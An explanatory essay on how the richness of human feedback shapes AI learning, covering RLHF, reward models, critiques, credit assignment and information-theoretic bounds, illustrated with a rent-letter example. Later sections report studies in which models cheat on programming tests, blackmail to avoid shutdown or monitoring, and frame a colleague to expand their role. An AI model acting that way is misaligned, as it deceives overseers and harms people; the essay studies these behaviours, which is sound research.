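# How the richness of human feedback shapes what AI systems learn from people

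## How AI systems are taught by human feedback

Human feedback is one of the main ways developers shape how AI systems behave. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and writing assistants, first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. This makes it fluent, but Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a fluent model may still give unhelpful, misleading or unsafe answers. Developers therefore show people what the model writes and adjust the model according to their reactions.

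A feedback signal is anything a person does in response to a learner's behaviour that the learner can use to change that behaviour. Its form, or modality, may be a number, a choice between two answers, a written comment, a facial expression or a tone of voice. Signals also differ in richness, which is how much the learner can infer from them about what the person wants and why. The method that made human feedback practical for language models relies on people choosing the better of two answers, a signal that is not very rich.

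### A letter about the rent

Suppose a letting agent asks an AI assistant to draft a letter to a tenant whose rent is going up. The assistant writes a friendly page that thanks the tenant for looking after the flat, mentions the new boiler, and gives the rent rise in the last line.

The agent might rate the letter 2 out of 5. A single number like this is scalar feedback. The agent might instead write "say the rise first", which is a critique because it tells the system in words what is wrong or right with an output. Or the agent might say nothing and frown when they reach the last line. A frown is an affective cue, a sign of feeling in a face, voice, gesture or wording.

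With only a score of 2, the assistant knows that the letter fell short but not why. The letter may be too long, too friendly for a business matter, or wrong about a fact, such as the date the new rent starts. It may also hide the rent increase from the person who has to pay it. Each fault needs a different fix, and an assistant that guesses wrong could write a shorter, less friendly letter that still leaves the increase until the end.

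The critique shows where in the letter the rent rise should go, but not why. The agent might care about being honest with tenants, or only about writing tidy business letters. The frown comes at the right moment, but it may be a reaction to the rent rise itself rather than to its place in the letter.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard way to change a system's behaviour using such reactions is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and changes to collect more of it. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. A language model's policy is in practice the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt.

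In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but nobody has a formula for a good letter. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports that when designers improvise a formula, the system tends to find behaviour that earns a high reward without doing what they meant. Having a person score every attempt is too expensive, because training can take hundreds or thousands of hours of trial and error.

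In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would judge an output, and used its predictions as the reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes this approach as separating learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it.

In the 2017 experiments, contractors watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and picked the better one. Each choice took three to five seconds. The researchers asked for comparisons because, in some domains, people found them easier to give than scores. Feedback on less than 1 per cent of the system's interactions was enough to train it, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip with about an hour of human time.

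With InstructGPT, OpenAI applied the method to a broad range of writing tasks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first had about 40 contractors write good replies to prompts, then trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate those replies. The three steps that followed remain the core of RLHF.

First, the contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four replies yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The contractors also rated replies from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether a reply contained made-up facts, but the reward model learned only from the rankings.

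The second step was to fit the reward model. This is a language model whose final layer developers have replaced, so that it puts out one number, r, for a whole reply. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects those numbers to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose letter A opens with the rent rise and scores 1.5, while letter B hides it and scores 0.5. Then r(B) − r(A) is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/(1 + 0.37) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a person will choose A about 73 times in 100. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

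Fitting means adjusting the reward model until it gives high probability to the choices people made. The usual penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. Picking B also leads to a larger adjustment, because the model gave B a lower probability.

Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the formula's prediction, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues stress. If both letters hide the rise, one still wins the comparison. The formula also puts everyone's judgements on one scale. Ouyang's contractors agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. The formula can treat their disagreements as chance variation, but then it doesn't distinguish a real difference of opinion from a slip of attention.

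In the third step, the policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for straying from the model that had learned by imitation:

r(reply) − β × log(new probability / old probability)

If training has made a certain letter ten times as likely as before, its score drops by about 2.3β, where β is a number the developers choose. Developers use this penalty because a reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement, and a policy trained to raise its score will exploit the imperfections. If the reward model scored warmer letters slightly higher, a policy trained without the penalty could make every letter warmer and warmer and earn more reward each time.

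Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that people preferred the replies of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. People even preferred a version of InstructGPT less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. The researchers cautioned that they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to "human values" more broadly.

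A later variant of this pipeline, direct preference optimisation, drops the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Other methods train on written feedback. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges these on a spectrum from keeping the whole critique to reducing it to one number.

### Human raters, written principles and AI judges

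In 2026, human choices between two answers are one of several things used to train AI systems. Since 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used a written list of principles that it calls a constitution. In the early version of the technique, as Anthropic described it, the model criticised and revised its own answers using the principles, and AI feedback replaced some of the human evaluation of outputs. Anthropic now has Claude use the constitution published in January 2026 to produce training material, including rankings of possible responses.

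People still provide feedback for training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a 2026 model, lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's crowd workers, along with safety evaluation and attempts to make the model misbehave. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material for the later stages of training, along with examples of following instructions and data for reinforcement learning.

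An AI judge can apply a principle such as "do not bury bad news" to far more letters than any team of contractors could read. But if the judge passes on only a ranking, the model being trained does not receive the principle behind it, just as it would not receive a human rater's reasons.

### Which part of the letter earned the 2

A learner that receives one score for a whole letter has to work out which part of the letter earned it, a problem called credit assignment. Researchers have known about this problem since at least 1961, when Marvin Minsky remarked that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions" (quoted in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

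For a language model, the decisions are tokens, the words and pieces of words that it produces one at a time. Some widely used training methods give every token in a reply the same credit. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, calls this a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter outputs. The algorithm behind InstructGPT does somewhat better because it keeps a running estimate of the expected score as the reply unfolds, but researchers still debate how good those estimates are.

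The problem gets worse as responses get longer. Zhang puts a typical reply in early RLHF at around 500 tokens. A reasoning model working on a competition mathematics problem may write 23,000, and in one software-engineering set-up an AI agent used about 131,000 tokens over 64 turns. If such an agent makes one bad move in its third turn and the task fails, dozens of sound moves afterwards receive the same penalty.

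Zhang also defines credit exactly, by comparing the average reward after a decision with the average reward when an alternative is substituted at the same point and everything afterward runs under the same conditions. Past records are a poor substitute for this comparison. Zhang constructs a case in which a hidden circumstance determines the decision every time and the reward never varies, so the same records are consistent with the decision having helped or done harm.

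The rent letter can be flawed even if every word in it is right, because its last line would have worked well as the first. A learner that penalized the tokens in that line could end up leaving the rent out altogether.

Large numbers of ratings can make up for some of this. If length, warmth, accuracy and the position of the bad news vary independently across thousands of rated letters, a system can learn from the scores alone which of these features lead raters to give lower scores. This is harder when the features tend to occur together.

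### Getting the rated cases right for the wrong reason

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) retells an old machine-learning parable in which someone trains a program to spot tanks hidden among trees. The program does very well, even on photographs held back to test it, but then fails on new ones. The original photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny day, so the program had learned to measure brightness.

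Something similar could happen with letters. If every evasive letter that raters mark down is also friendly, "be less friendly" fits the ratings as well as "do not hide bad news". The difference between the two standards appears only later, perhaps when a clinic asks for a letter about a test result and the assistant writes a curt one that gives the result only in an enclosure.

Value learning means using evidence about people to learn a standard of what is good or acceptable that carries over to new cases. It requires more than a high score on the cases people rated, because several standards can produce the same score. Soares, writing about far more powerful systems than letter-writing assistants, concluded that a safe learner must notice the dimensions its data don't cover and ask its operators about them. Choosing the questions is also hard. Soares imagines a system that spends weeks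 asking about wind and elevation before asking about anything people care about.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) proposes another way to fill the gaps. It argues that human values have a rational structure, so a learner can infer some values from others as well as from behaviour. For example, someone who objects to a hidden rent rise and to hidden bank charges probably objects to hidden side effects too. How much a learner can infer this way depends on how consistent people are.

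There is experimental evidence of the gap between rated cases and new ones. Anthropic tests its models on fictional dilemmas in which the model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, most of the alignment training for its Claude 4 models was ordinary RLHF on chat conversations. This training had been enough for chat, but it did not carry over to settings where the model used software tools.

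The company then trained a model on examples of good conduct in dilemmas very similar to those in the test. Misbehaviour fell only from 22 per cent to 15 per cent. When researchers rewrote the same kind of examples so that the replies also weighed the values at stake, misbehaviour fell to 3 per cent. A very different set of examples, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice, achieved the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on that set also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

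These examples were model-written replies to imitate, without feedback from human raters, so they are at best indirect evidence about critiques. They are relevant to the tank problem because the first two sets showed similar conduct but differed in whether they included the reasons for it. Anthropic researchers working on a related method say they aim to get a model to do "the right thing for the right reasons".

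### Why infants are relevant

Human infants begin to learn norms before they can understand explanations. A ten-month-old who pulls her brother's hair cannot follow a sentence about how it feels to him, but within a second or two she hears a sharp voice, sees a changed face and feels a hand loosening her fingers. From many such moments, children begin to learn what counts as hurting someone. Psychologists have studied which of these signals infants use, including in social referencing, where a baby who is unsure what to do relies on another person's emotional reaction. A language model, by contrast, can easily read a page of reasons, but in much of its training the feedback has been a single number. Research on infants can help show what a learner who cannot yet use reasons can learn from facial expressions, tone of voice and good timing.

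## What makes a feedback signal rich

The richness of a feedback signal depends only on how much information it gives the learner, meaning how far it narrows down what the person wants. People easily confuse this with three other properties of the signal. Its modality is its form, its expressiveness is how much of their meaning the channel lets the person convey, and its raw size is its length in characters or bytes.

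A feedback signal can have some of these properties and lack others. The letting agent can write anything in a text box, but if the agent writes, "I'm sorry, but this really isn't what I was hoping for, so please try again," the assistant learns little more than it would from a rating of 2 out of 5. A two-second video of the agent's frown can take up a megabyte and still not show whether the agent dislikes the letter or the rent rise.

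A feedback channel can also let people say exactly what they mean but pass little of it to the learner. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple way to process written feedback, in which a classifier turns each comment into −1, 0 or +1 according to its sentiment. If a person writes "say the rise first", the learner receives only one of those three numbers.

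### Three bits about the fault

Suppose the assistant knows that its letter has exactly one of eight equally likely faults, such as a buried rent rise, and that each would earn a 2 out of 5. A rating of 2 gives the assistant no information about which fault the letter has, so the probability of each stays at 1 in 8.

Suppose an AI's output has one of eight equally likely faults. A critique that names the fault narrows the eight possibilities to one. Information theory measures this narrowing in bits. Each bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so the critique gives log2(8) = 3 bits. A vaguer remark that fits two of the faults, such as "something is off in the last line", gives 2 bits.

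A rating gives 1 bit about the fault, rather than zero, if four of the faults would earn a 2 and the other four a 3. A five-point scale can give at most log2(5), or about 2.3 bits, and a choice between two letters can give at most 1. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that language models usually learn from a single bit per attempt, which they call an "unreasonably uninformative source".

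How much information feedback carries depends on the question it is used to answer. The rating of 2 shows that the letter is poor. The critique "say the rise first" identifies the fault but doesn't show whether the agent's reason is honesty or tidiness. If those two reasons are equally likely, telling them apart takes one more bit, which the agent could supply by adding "so they can't miss it". For value learning, that bit may matter more than the first three, because it affects how the assistant would write the clinic's letter about a test result.

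The length of a message is a poor guide to how rich it is as feedback. "Say the rise first" has 18 characters, which a computer typically stores in 144 bits, but it gives 3 bits of information about the fault.

The amount of information also depends on what the learner already knew. If the assistant had put the chance of a buried rise at one half, naming that fault would give it only 1 bit. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) offers some evidence of this. The researchers asked a large and a small language model to improve flawed responses, with and without feedback on them. On naturalistic data, feedback helped the small model more, raising the share of problems it resolved from 26 to 53 per cent, compared with an increase from 70 to 89 per cent for the large model.

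### Learning by ruling out hypotheses

Counting bits is easy when someone can list the possible faults in advance. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) developed a more general theory for a learner that receives feedback only in words. In each round the learner takes an action, such as writing a letter, and earns a reward between 0 and 1 that it never sees. The learner's regret is the total reward it misses by not taking the best action every time.

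The learner begins with a set of hypotheses. Each is a text description complete enough to determine how good every action is and what feedback it would receive. One hypothesis might describe an agent who wants tenants to see bad news at once, and another an agent who wants short letters.

A verifier then checks each hypothesis against the feedback. It returns 0 if the two are consistent and a penalty of up to 1 if they are not. Xu and colleagues compare this to a unit test in software, because passing means only that nothing has contradicted the hypothesis yet, not that it is true.

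One example is a learner trying to work out whether a coin lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The learner calls heads and receives the feedback "match", meaning the coin landed heads. This rules out 0 but neither of the other probabilities. If the feedback had instead been "miss" with a comment that the coin seems to favour tails, the learner could also have counted the comment as evidence against 0.5.

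The transfer eluder dimension measures how hard a task is to learn from feedback. Suppose a learner has feedback on several letters it has written, and two hypotheses fit all of that feedback but disagree about how good the next letter would be. Writing the next letter is then still a test. The dimension is the length of the longest possible sequence of actions in which every action is a test in this sense. When the dimension is small, a little feedback resolves much of the learner's uncertainty.

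The exact definition uses a tolerance, ε, for disagreements too small to matter. An action a depends on earlier actions if any two hypotheses η and η′ that satisfy

sum over earlier actions of (expected penalty for η if η′ is true − lowest possible expected penalty) ≤ ε²

also predict nearly the same reward for a, so that |r(η, a) − r(η′, a)| ≤ ε. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which no action depends on those before it, at some tolerance of ε or more. An older measure, the eluder dimension, uses rewards for both the past evidence and the new prediction. In the transfer version, the evidence comes from feedback and the prediction is about reward.

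### From 10,000 letters to one

Xu and colleagues work out the dimension for a task with L steps and S options at each step. The reward is 1 for the single correct sequence and 0 for any other. For example, if a letter has four paragraphs and each has ten possible versions, then L = 4 and S = 10. There are 10,000 possible letters, and the agent will accept only one.

| Feedback on a wrong letter | Order of the dimension | With S = 10 and L = 4 | Letters still possible after one wrong try |
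|---|---|---|---|
| Only that it is wrong | S^L | 10,000 | 9,999 |
| Which paragraph is the first wrong one | S × L | 40 | 9,000 |
| The right version of that paragraph | L | 4 | 1,000 |
| The whole correct letter | constant | 1 | 1 |

The last column covers the case where the first paragraph is wrong, which happens nine times out of ten if the learner guesses at random. A bare rejection rules out only the letter the learner tried. If the learner finds out that the first paragraph is wrong, it can discard all 1,000 letters that begin that way and then work out the paragraphs one at a time. A correction supplies the right version of the paragraph, so the learner doesn't have to search through the ten versions, and the complete letter ends the search altogether.

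Finding one letter among 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits of information. The first bare rejection provides roughly 0.00014 of a bit, while a correction to the first paragraph provides 3.3. The gap widens as the task gets longer, since adding a fifth paragraph raises the reward-only figure from 10,000 to 100,000 but raises the figure for locating the first mistake only from 40 to 50.

Feedback does not have to be in words to have this advantage. Suppose the agent scored each letter from 0 to 4 for the number of correct paragraphs. The learner could change one paragraph at a time, watch the score, and find the right letter in at most 37 tries. The score would be about as useful as a sentence saying where the first mistake is.

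The example also makes bare rewards look especially weak because it has one right answer and no partial credit, whereas many different rent letters would satisfy a real agent. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) allows more than one right answer and treats feedback as evidence about hidden requirements. The learner's main goal is to reach a set of actions that meets all of them, such as the letters that state the new rent in the first line and give the correct date.

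More generally, Xu and colleagues also prove that if the verifier can use the feedback to distinguish any two hypotheses that differ in reward, the transfer eluder dimension is no larger than the ordinary one, up to a scaling of the penalty. Under that condition, learning from language is no harder than learning from rewards and may be much easier.

In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards. The model still failed all four attempts at 29 per cent of its training questions. The researchers then gave it written feedback on those failures and asked it to retry. When told only that its solution was incorrect, the model fixed 7.05 per cent of the questions. Adding the correct final answer made no real difference, at 6.88 per cent. With a step-by-step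 critique, the model fixed 55.37 per cent.

All three messages were text. The correct answer gives only the final result, but the critique can identify the mistake in the working. A model wrote the critiques, and only about 60 per cent counted as valid. Some of the gain may also have come from critiques that included correct working, which would make them partly demonstrations.

### Acting on the hypotheses that survive

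Xu and colleagues turned their theory into an algorithm called HELiX, short for Hypothesis Elimination using Language-informed Exploration. In each round, HELiX discards hypotheses that fit the feedback clearly worse than the best-fitting one. If one action is best under every remaining hypothesis, HELiX takes it. Otherwise, it picks the hypothesis that predicts the highest reward and acts as if it were true. This either earns that reward or produces feedback that helps rule out the hypothesis.

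They prove that total regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4) times the square root of the dimension, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on average regret per round therefore shrinks slowly, and halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds. For the four-paragraph letter, the square root of the dimension is 100 with bare rejections and 2 with corrections.

The rule about agreement saves effort, but it limits value learning. Suppose two hypotheses remain, one about honesty and one about tidiness, and under either one the letter should put the rise first. HELiX writes that letter without testing which hypothesis is true. This is sensible if the only task is the rent letter, but an assistant that later writes for the clinic would need to tell the two hypotheses apart.

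In one version of the method, the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 proposed three hypotheses and an action for each, then scored every action under every hypothesis. In the games Battleship and Minesweeper, it collected more reward than the same model following a single line of reasoning, but used about four times as many tokens. The feedback consisted of hits, misses and partly revealed maps, so the results do not show how well the method would handle people's critiques.

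### When the assumptions fail

The guarantees assume that the learner can interpret the feedback, that the feedback is unbiased, and that the truth is among the hypotheses.

A long message can be useless as feedback. A million random characters make a very large message that can barely be compressed, but every hypothesis is equally consistent with it. The learner therefore can't rule any out, and the transfer eluder dimension is infinite. A detailed critique would be just as useless to an assistant that couldn't read the language it was written in.

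Partly misunderstanding feedback also has a lasting effect. If the verifier's average error is Δ, the regret bound gains a term of order √Δ in every round, and further rounds do not remove it. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found a related problem in practice. When a feedback generator with access to nearly complete correct answers gave language models targeted advice on their mistakes, the models improved but levelled off below the accuracy they should have reached. The paper attributed most of the remaining errors to the models' failure to use the feedback, and fewer to faults in the feedback.

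Unbiased feedback may contain mistakes, as long as they average out in favour of the true hypothesis. But if the agent feels awkward about the rent rise and always complains about the letter's length instead, the assistant will infer that the agent wants short letters, and each new complaint will increase its confidence. Differences between raters that the learner cannot observe may mislead it similarly.

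If the true hypothesis is missing from the learner's candidates, the learner picks whichever one fits best. An assistant with no hypothesis about tenants' interests might conclude that the letting agent likes important figures near the top of the page. HELiX might not detect the error, because it compares each hypothesis with the best-fitting one rather than with a fixed standard. When Xu and colleagues checked ten Battleship games by hand, the true hypothesis was among the model's candidates at about 96 per cent of steps, but ship positions on a grid are much easier to list than the things a letting agent might care about.

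The dimension is an imperfect measure of difficulty. If feedback states the best action, the task is easy, but the dimension can still be infinite because the learner knows nothing about the rewards of other actions. No one can estimate the dimension directly for a working language model, either.

### A signal as a choice among signals

To interpret a signal, a learner also needs to know what else the person could have done. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every signal as a choice from a set of options. A grounding function, ψ, links each option to a behaviour of the robot or other system. The person is more likely to choose an option if it corresponds to behaviour with a higher reward:

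P(c) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / sum of exp(β × r(ψ(c′))) over all options c′

β describes how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0, they choose at random. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the one RLHF uses for comparisons. The learner uses the formula to infer rewards from choices, giving more weight to the reward functions that make the person's choice likely.

Some choice sets are obvious. A person comparing two letters has two options. Someone who switches a robot off could have done nothing, so the robot can infer that stopping was better than whatever it was about to do. A robot can also work out what a person meant by considering what else they could have said. Never moving would literally obey "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted the robot to stay still would probably have said so.

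Praise and blame also need to be interpreted this way. Jeon and colleagues cite studies finding that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations. They therefore interpret punishment as a preference for the behaviour the person expected. On that reading, the agent who rated the letter 2 out of 5 was comparing it with one the assistant has never seen.

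The form of feedback a person chooses can itself be evidence. If someone switches the assistant off instead of writing a correction, that suggests a correction would not have been enough. Jeon and colleagues call this choice between forms of feedback a meta-choice.

People rarely say what options they had, so the learner has to infer them. Suppose the agent's software offers two templates, one with the rent rise in the last line and one with it on a separate sheet. The agent picks the last line, but the assistant infers that the choice was between the last line and the first.

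Suppose the assistant starts with two equally likely hypotheses. One is that the agent wants the rise to be as visible as possible, with rewards of 2 for the first line, 0 for the last and −2 for the separate sheet. The other is that the agent wants it hidden, with those rewards reversed. With β = 1 and the true pair of options, the formula raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 88 per cent. With the mistaken pair, the same choice by the agent makes the assistant 88 per cent confident that the agent wants the rise hidden.

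*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this kind of error. It describes a shopper who notices only an expensive packet of peanuts because of its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw a cheaper, fuller packet concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

The researchers simulated a person and a robot in small grid worlds containing lava, and sorted the robot's mistakes about the person's choice set into five classes. They measured how much reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the true set. The worst class resembled the template example: the robot wrongly assumed that the person could choose the best option, and it left out options that the person did have. This class had an average loss of 2.059, against 0.228 and −0.001 for two neighbouring classes. The median loss was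 zero in every class, so a few large losses produced the high average.

Freedman and colleagues proved that if the person would give the same feedback from either of two sets, the gains and losses from confusing the sets can cancel out on average. They suggest that a robot should err towards assuming a larger set. In the template example, an assistant that assumed the person could choose from all three letters would learn nothing from the choice and stay at even odds, but it would not come to believe the opposite of the truth.

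### What a rich signal costs the person

Feedback that would help a model learn is useless if people will not give it. Metz and colleagues surveyed 141 papers and identified seven qualities of good feedback. Two concern the person giving it: how well it expresses what they mean, and how little time and mental effort it takes. Another is how much it teaches the model. A frown takes no conscious effort, a rating takes a little, and a written explanation or demonstration takes concentration.

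More freedom can also make feedback less consistent. Metz and colleagues expect people to vary most when they create a demonstration from scratch, and least when they compare examples they are shown. They suggest that simple feedback can be enough for tasks with a clear outcome, such as putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher, while open-ended tasks call for more expressive forms. They based these expectations on the literature and did not test them by having people try each form.

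Simple signals can sometimes convey information as quickly as rich ones. Three perfectly chosen comparisons could identify one fault among eight (3 bits) in about twelve seconds at the pace of the contractors in Christiano's experiments, and writing a critique may take at least that long. But to choose those comparisons, someone would have to know the eight faults beforehand and prepare pairs of letters that distinguish them. In a critique, the agent can point out a fault that nobody had listed.

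At the other extreme, the agent could write the whole letter. This is the most informative feedback in Xu's example, but the agent would then be doing the assistant's job. Song and colleagues see written feedback as a middle ground, richer than a score and easier to provide than a demonstration. One of their methods, self-distillation, trains a model to produce on its first attempt what it would otherwise write only after a critique.

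The learner can also help decide which kind of feedback to request. Jeon and colleagues propose that it estimate how much information each kind would provide, allowing for the person's time. In their test environments, demonstrations were most useful at the start, when the learner knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. A letting agent might similarly write one good letter and then choose between the assistant's drafts.

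## What ratings and comparisons keep and lose

Ratings and comparisons give the learner a verdict without the reasons for it. Some researchers have still argued that a single number is enough, in principle, to define any goal.

### The case for a single number

In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of one number that the learner receives over time. He called this the reward hypothesis.

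Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They describe a goal as a set of preferences over histories, meaning records of everything the learner sees and does, and over gambles between histories. Four of their conditions come from the standard theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
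- Transitivity: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of C into both A and B doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth condition is their own and concerns time. Putting the same step in front of two histories may shrink the difference between them, but it can't reverse it. Preferences meet all five conditions if and only if some reward r reproduces them through the rule

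value(step t, then history h) = r(t) + γ(t) × value(h)

where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the rest of the history counts.

Some reasonable goals break these conditions. Suppose an agency wants its letters to be as warm as possible, provided their average clarity doesn't fall below zero. Letter A has warmth 1 and clarity 0. Letter B has warmth 3 but clarity −1, so the agency prefers A. Now suppose half of its letters will be a plain notice with warmth 0 and clarity 1. Mixed with the notice, A averages 0.5 for warmth and 0.5 for clarity, while B averages 1.5 and 0. Both mixtures satisfy the rule, so the agency now prefers B, which is warmer. That violates independence, so no single reward can represent the agency's goal.

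Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, proved that scalar rewards of the usual kind cannot express some goals with several objectives, some goals that avoid risk, and some goals about what remains possible as well as what happens. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that they also cannot express goals whose outcomes a person cannot rank or measure on a common scale. For example, someone torn between justice and mercy may prefer neither and still not be indifferent. Whether such cases refute the hypothesis depends on whether a goal must meet the five conditions to be coherent. People who think it must can reply that the agency should reconsider its rule.

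Even if the hypothesis is right and a suitable number exists, the agent's 2 out of 5 is a quick judgement about one letter, not that number. The assistant has to work out from it what the agent would want in all the other letters.

The practical case for ratings and comparisons is strong. Both are quick to give, and a developer can average ten thousand ratings, which nobody can do with ten thousand critiques. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers had used RLHF or its variants on ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 and Claude.

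If raters see everything that matters and choose according to the usual formula, unlimited comparisons provably reveal every difference in value between outcomes. That is enough for a learner to find the best behaviour without being given the raters' reasons. But in practice, comparisons are limited, raters disagree, and they often don't see everything that matters.

### Different lessons from the same reward

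When feedback is limited, what a learner takes from a reward can depend on what it thinks the reward was for. Jose and Stastny tested this in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) by rewarding a language model for cheating. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong. The model could still pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers. Its instructions hinted at both tricks. In the runs where the model discovered how to cheat, it ended up cheating almost every time.

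The researchers then tested the models in situations unrelated to programming. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would monitor it. In another, a trading assistant could expand its own role by framing a colleague for breaking the rules. An automated auditor also looked for deception and other misconduct in a wide range of conversations. Behavior worsened across these tests only in models that had learned to cheat.

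In other runs, the prompt stated that passing the tests was the only goal and that cheating was acceptable in this case. These models also learned to cheat, but their misconduct scores were very close to those of models that had never cheated. Both sets of runs rewarded passing the tests, but a sentence or two about what was allowed changed how much learning to cheat affected the models' other behavior.

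Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggest a reason in *Inoculation Prompting*. When a prompt already accounts for a behaviour, the behaviour surprises the model less, so training puts less pressure on the model to change how it acts in general. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered new questions in English, often still in capitals.

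A similar technique helped with the tank problem, in which a learner picks up a feature that merely accompanies the right answer. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model to score restaurant reviews. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambience had a high score and every other review had a low one. The model did badly on test reviews with the reverse pattern. Telling the model during training to score reviews higher if they mentioned ambience recovered most of the lost accuracy, at least with the best wording. In both studies the models imitated fixed examples and received no rewards, so the studies support the explanation only indirectly.

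The effect of such prompts is fragile. In a test about agreeing with users' wrong answers, Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Jose and Stastny note that the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from permission when it replicated the cheating experiment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained on insecure code with such a prompt still misbehaved when they later received certain other prompts. The training prompt may therefore have limited the misbehavior to particular contexts without removing it.

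Explaining in advance worked less well than explaining at the time. Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. Its answers then described cheating favourably, even when challenged. But once rewarded for cheating, it behaved worse than cheating models that were not trained on the documents. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined scale where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between cheating and misconduct. They used only one model and one set of tasks, so other models might respond differently.

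A high rating for the rent letter could also teach different lessons. If the agent asked for a gentle letter that leaves the figures until the end, the rating may teach the assistant to follow instructions. If the assistant decided on its own to hide the rent increase at the end, the same rating may teach it that misleading tenants is acceptable.

### Scores for separate attributes

One possible fix is to ask for a separate rating of each quality. The agent could rate the letter 1 for openness, 5 for warmth and 5 for accuracy. The assistant would then learn which quality was lacking without the agent having to write any comments.

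Averaging the scores removes much of this advantage. The letter above averages 3.67, and so does one that scores 4 for openness, 3 for warmth and 4 for accuracy. Requiring at least 3 for openness would reject the first letter and accept the second. Bowling and colleagues cite a proof that several rewards can express more goals than one reward can, although the extra goals violate at least one of the paper's conditions. Their example is an automated taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Keeping the three scores separate postpones the decision about how to trade them against each other, but someone has to make it before the taxi can choose a route.

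Silver and other defenders of a single reward argue that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes this. Even if one number is enough, somebody has to choose the weights, and when a rater gives only an overall score, the learner has to infer them.

Attribute scores also depend on someone having thought of the right attributes. If the form has no line for openness, the agent may mark the letter down for warmth, and the assistant will try to make the next one warmer. Even a low score for openness wouldn't show why openness matters or when something else might matter more. In the cheating experiment, a separate score for honest methods could have discouraged cheating, but it would not have shown the model that cheating was acceptable in that exercise. A written reason can include this information without anyone adding a new line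 to the form.

### When two groups of raters disagree

Developers usually pool judgements from many people, and a reward model that receives only the letters and the choices has no information about who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity, their mood or the instructions they were following.

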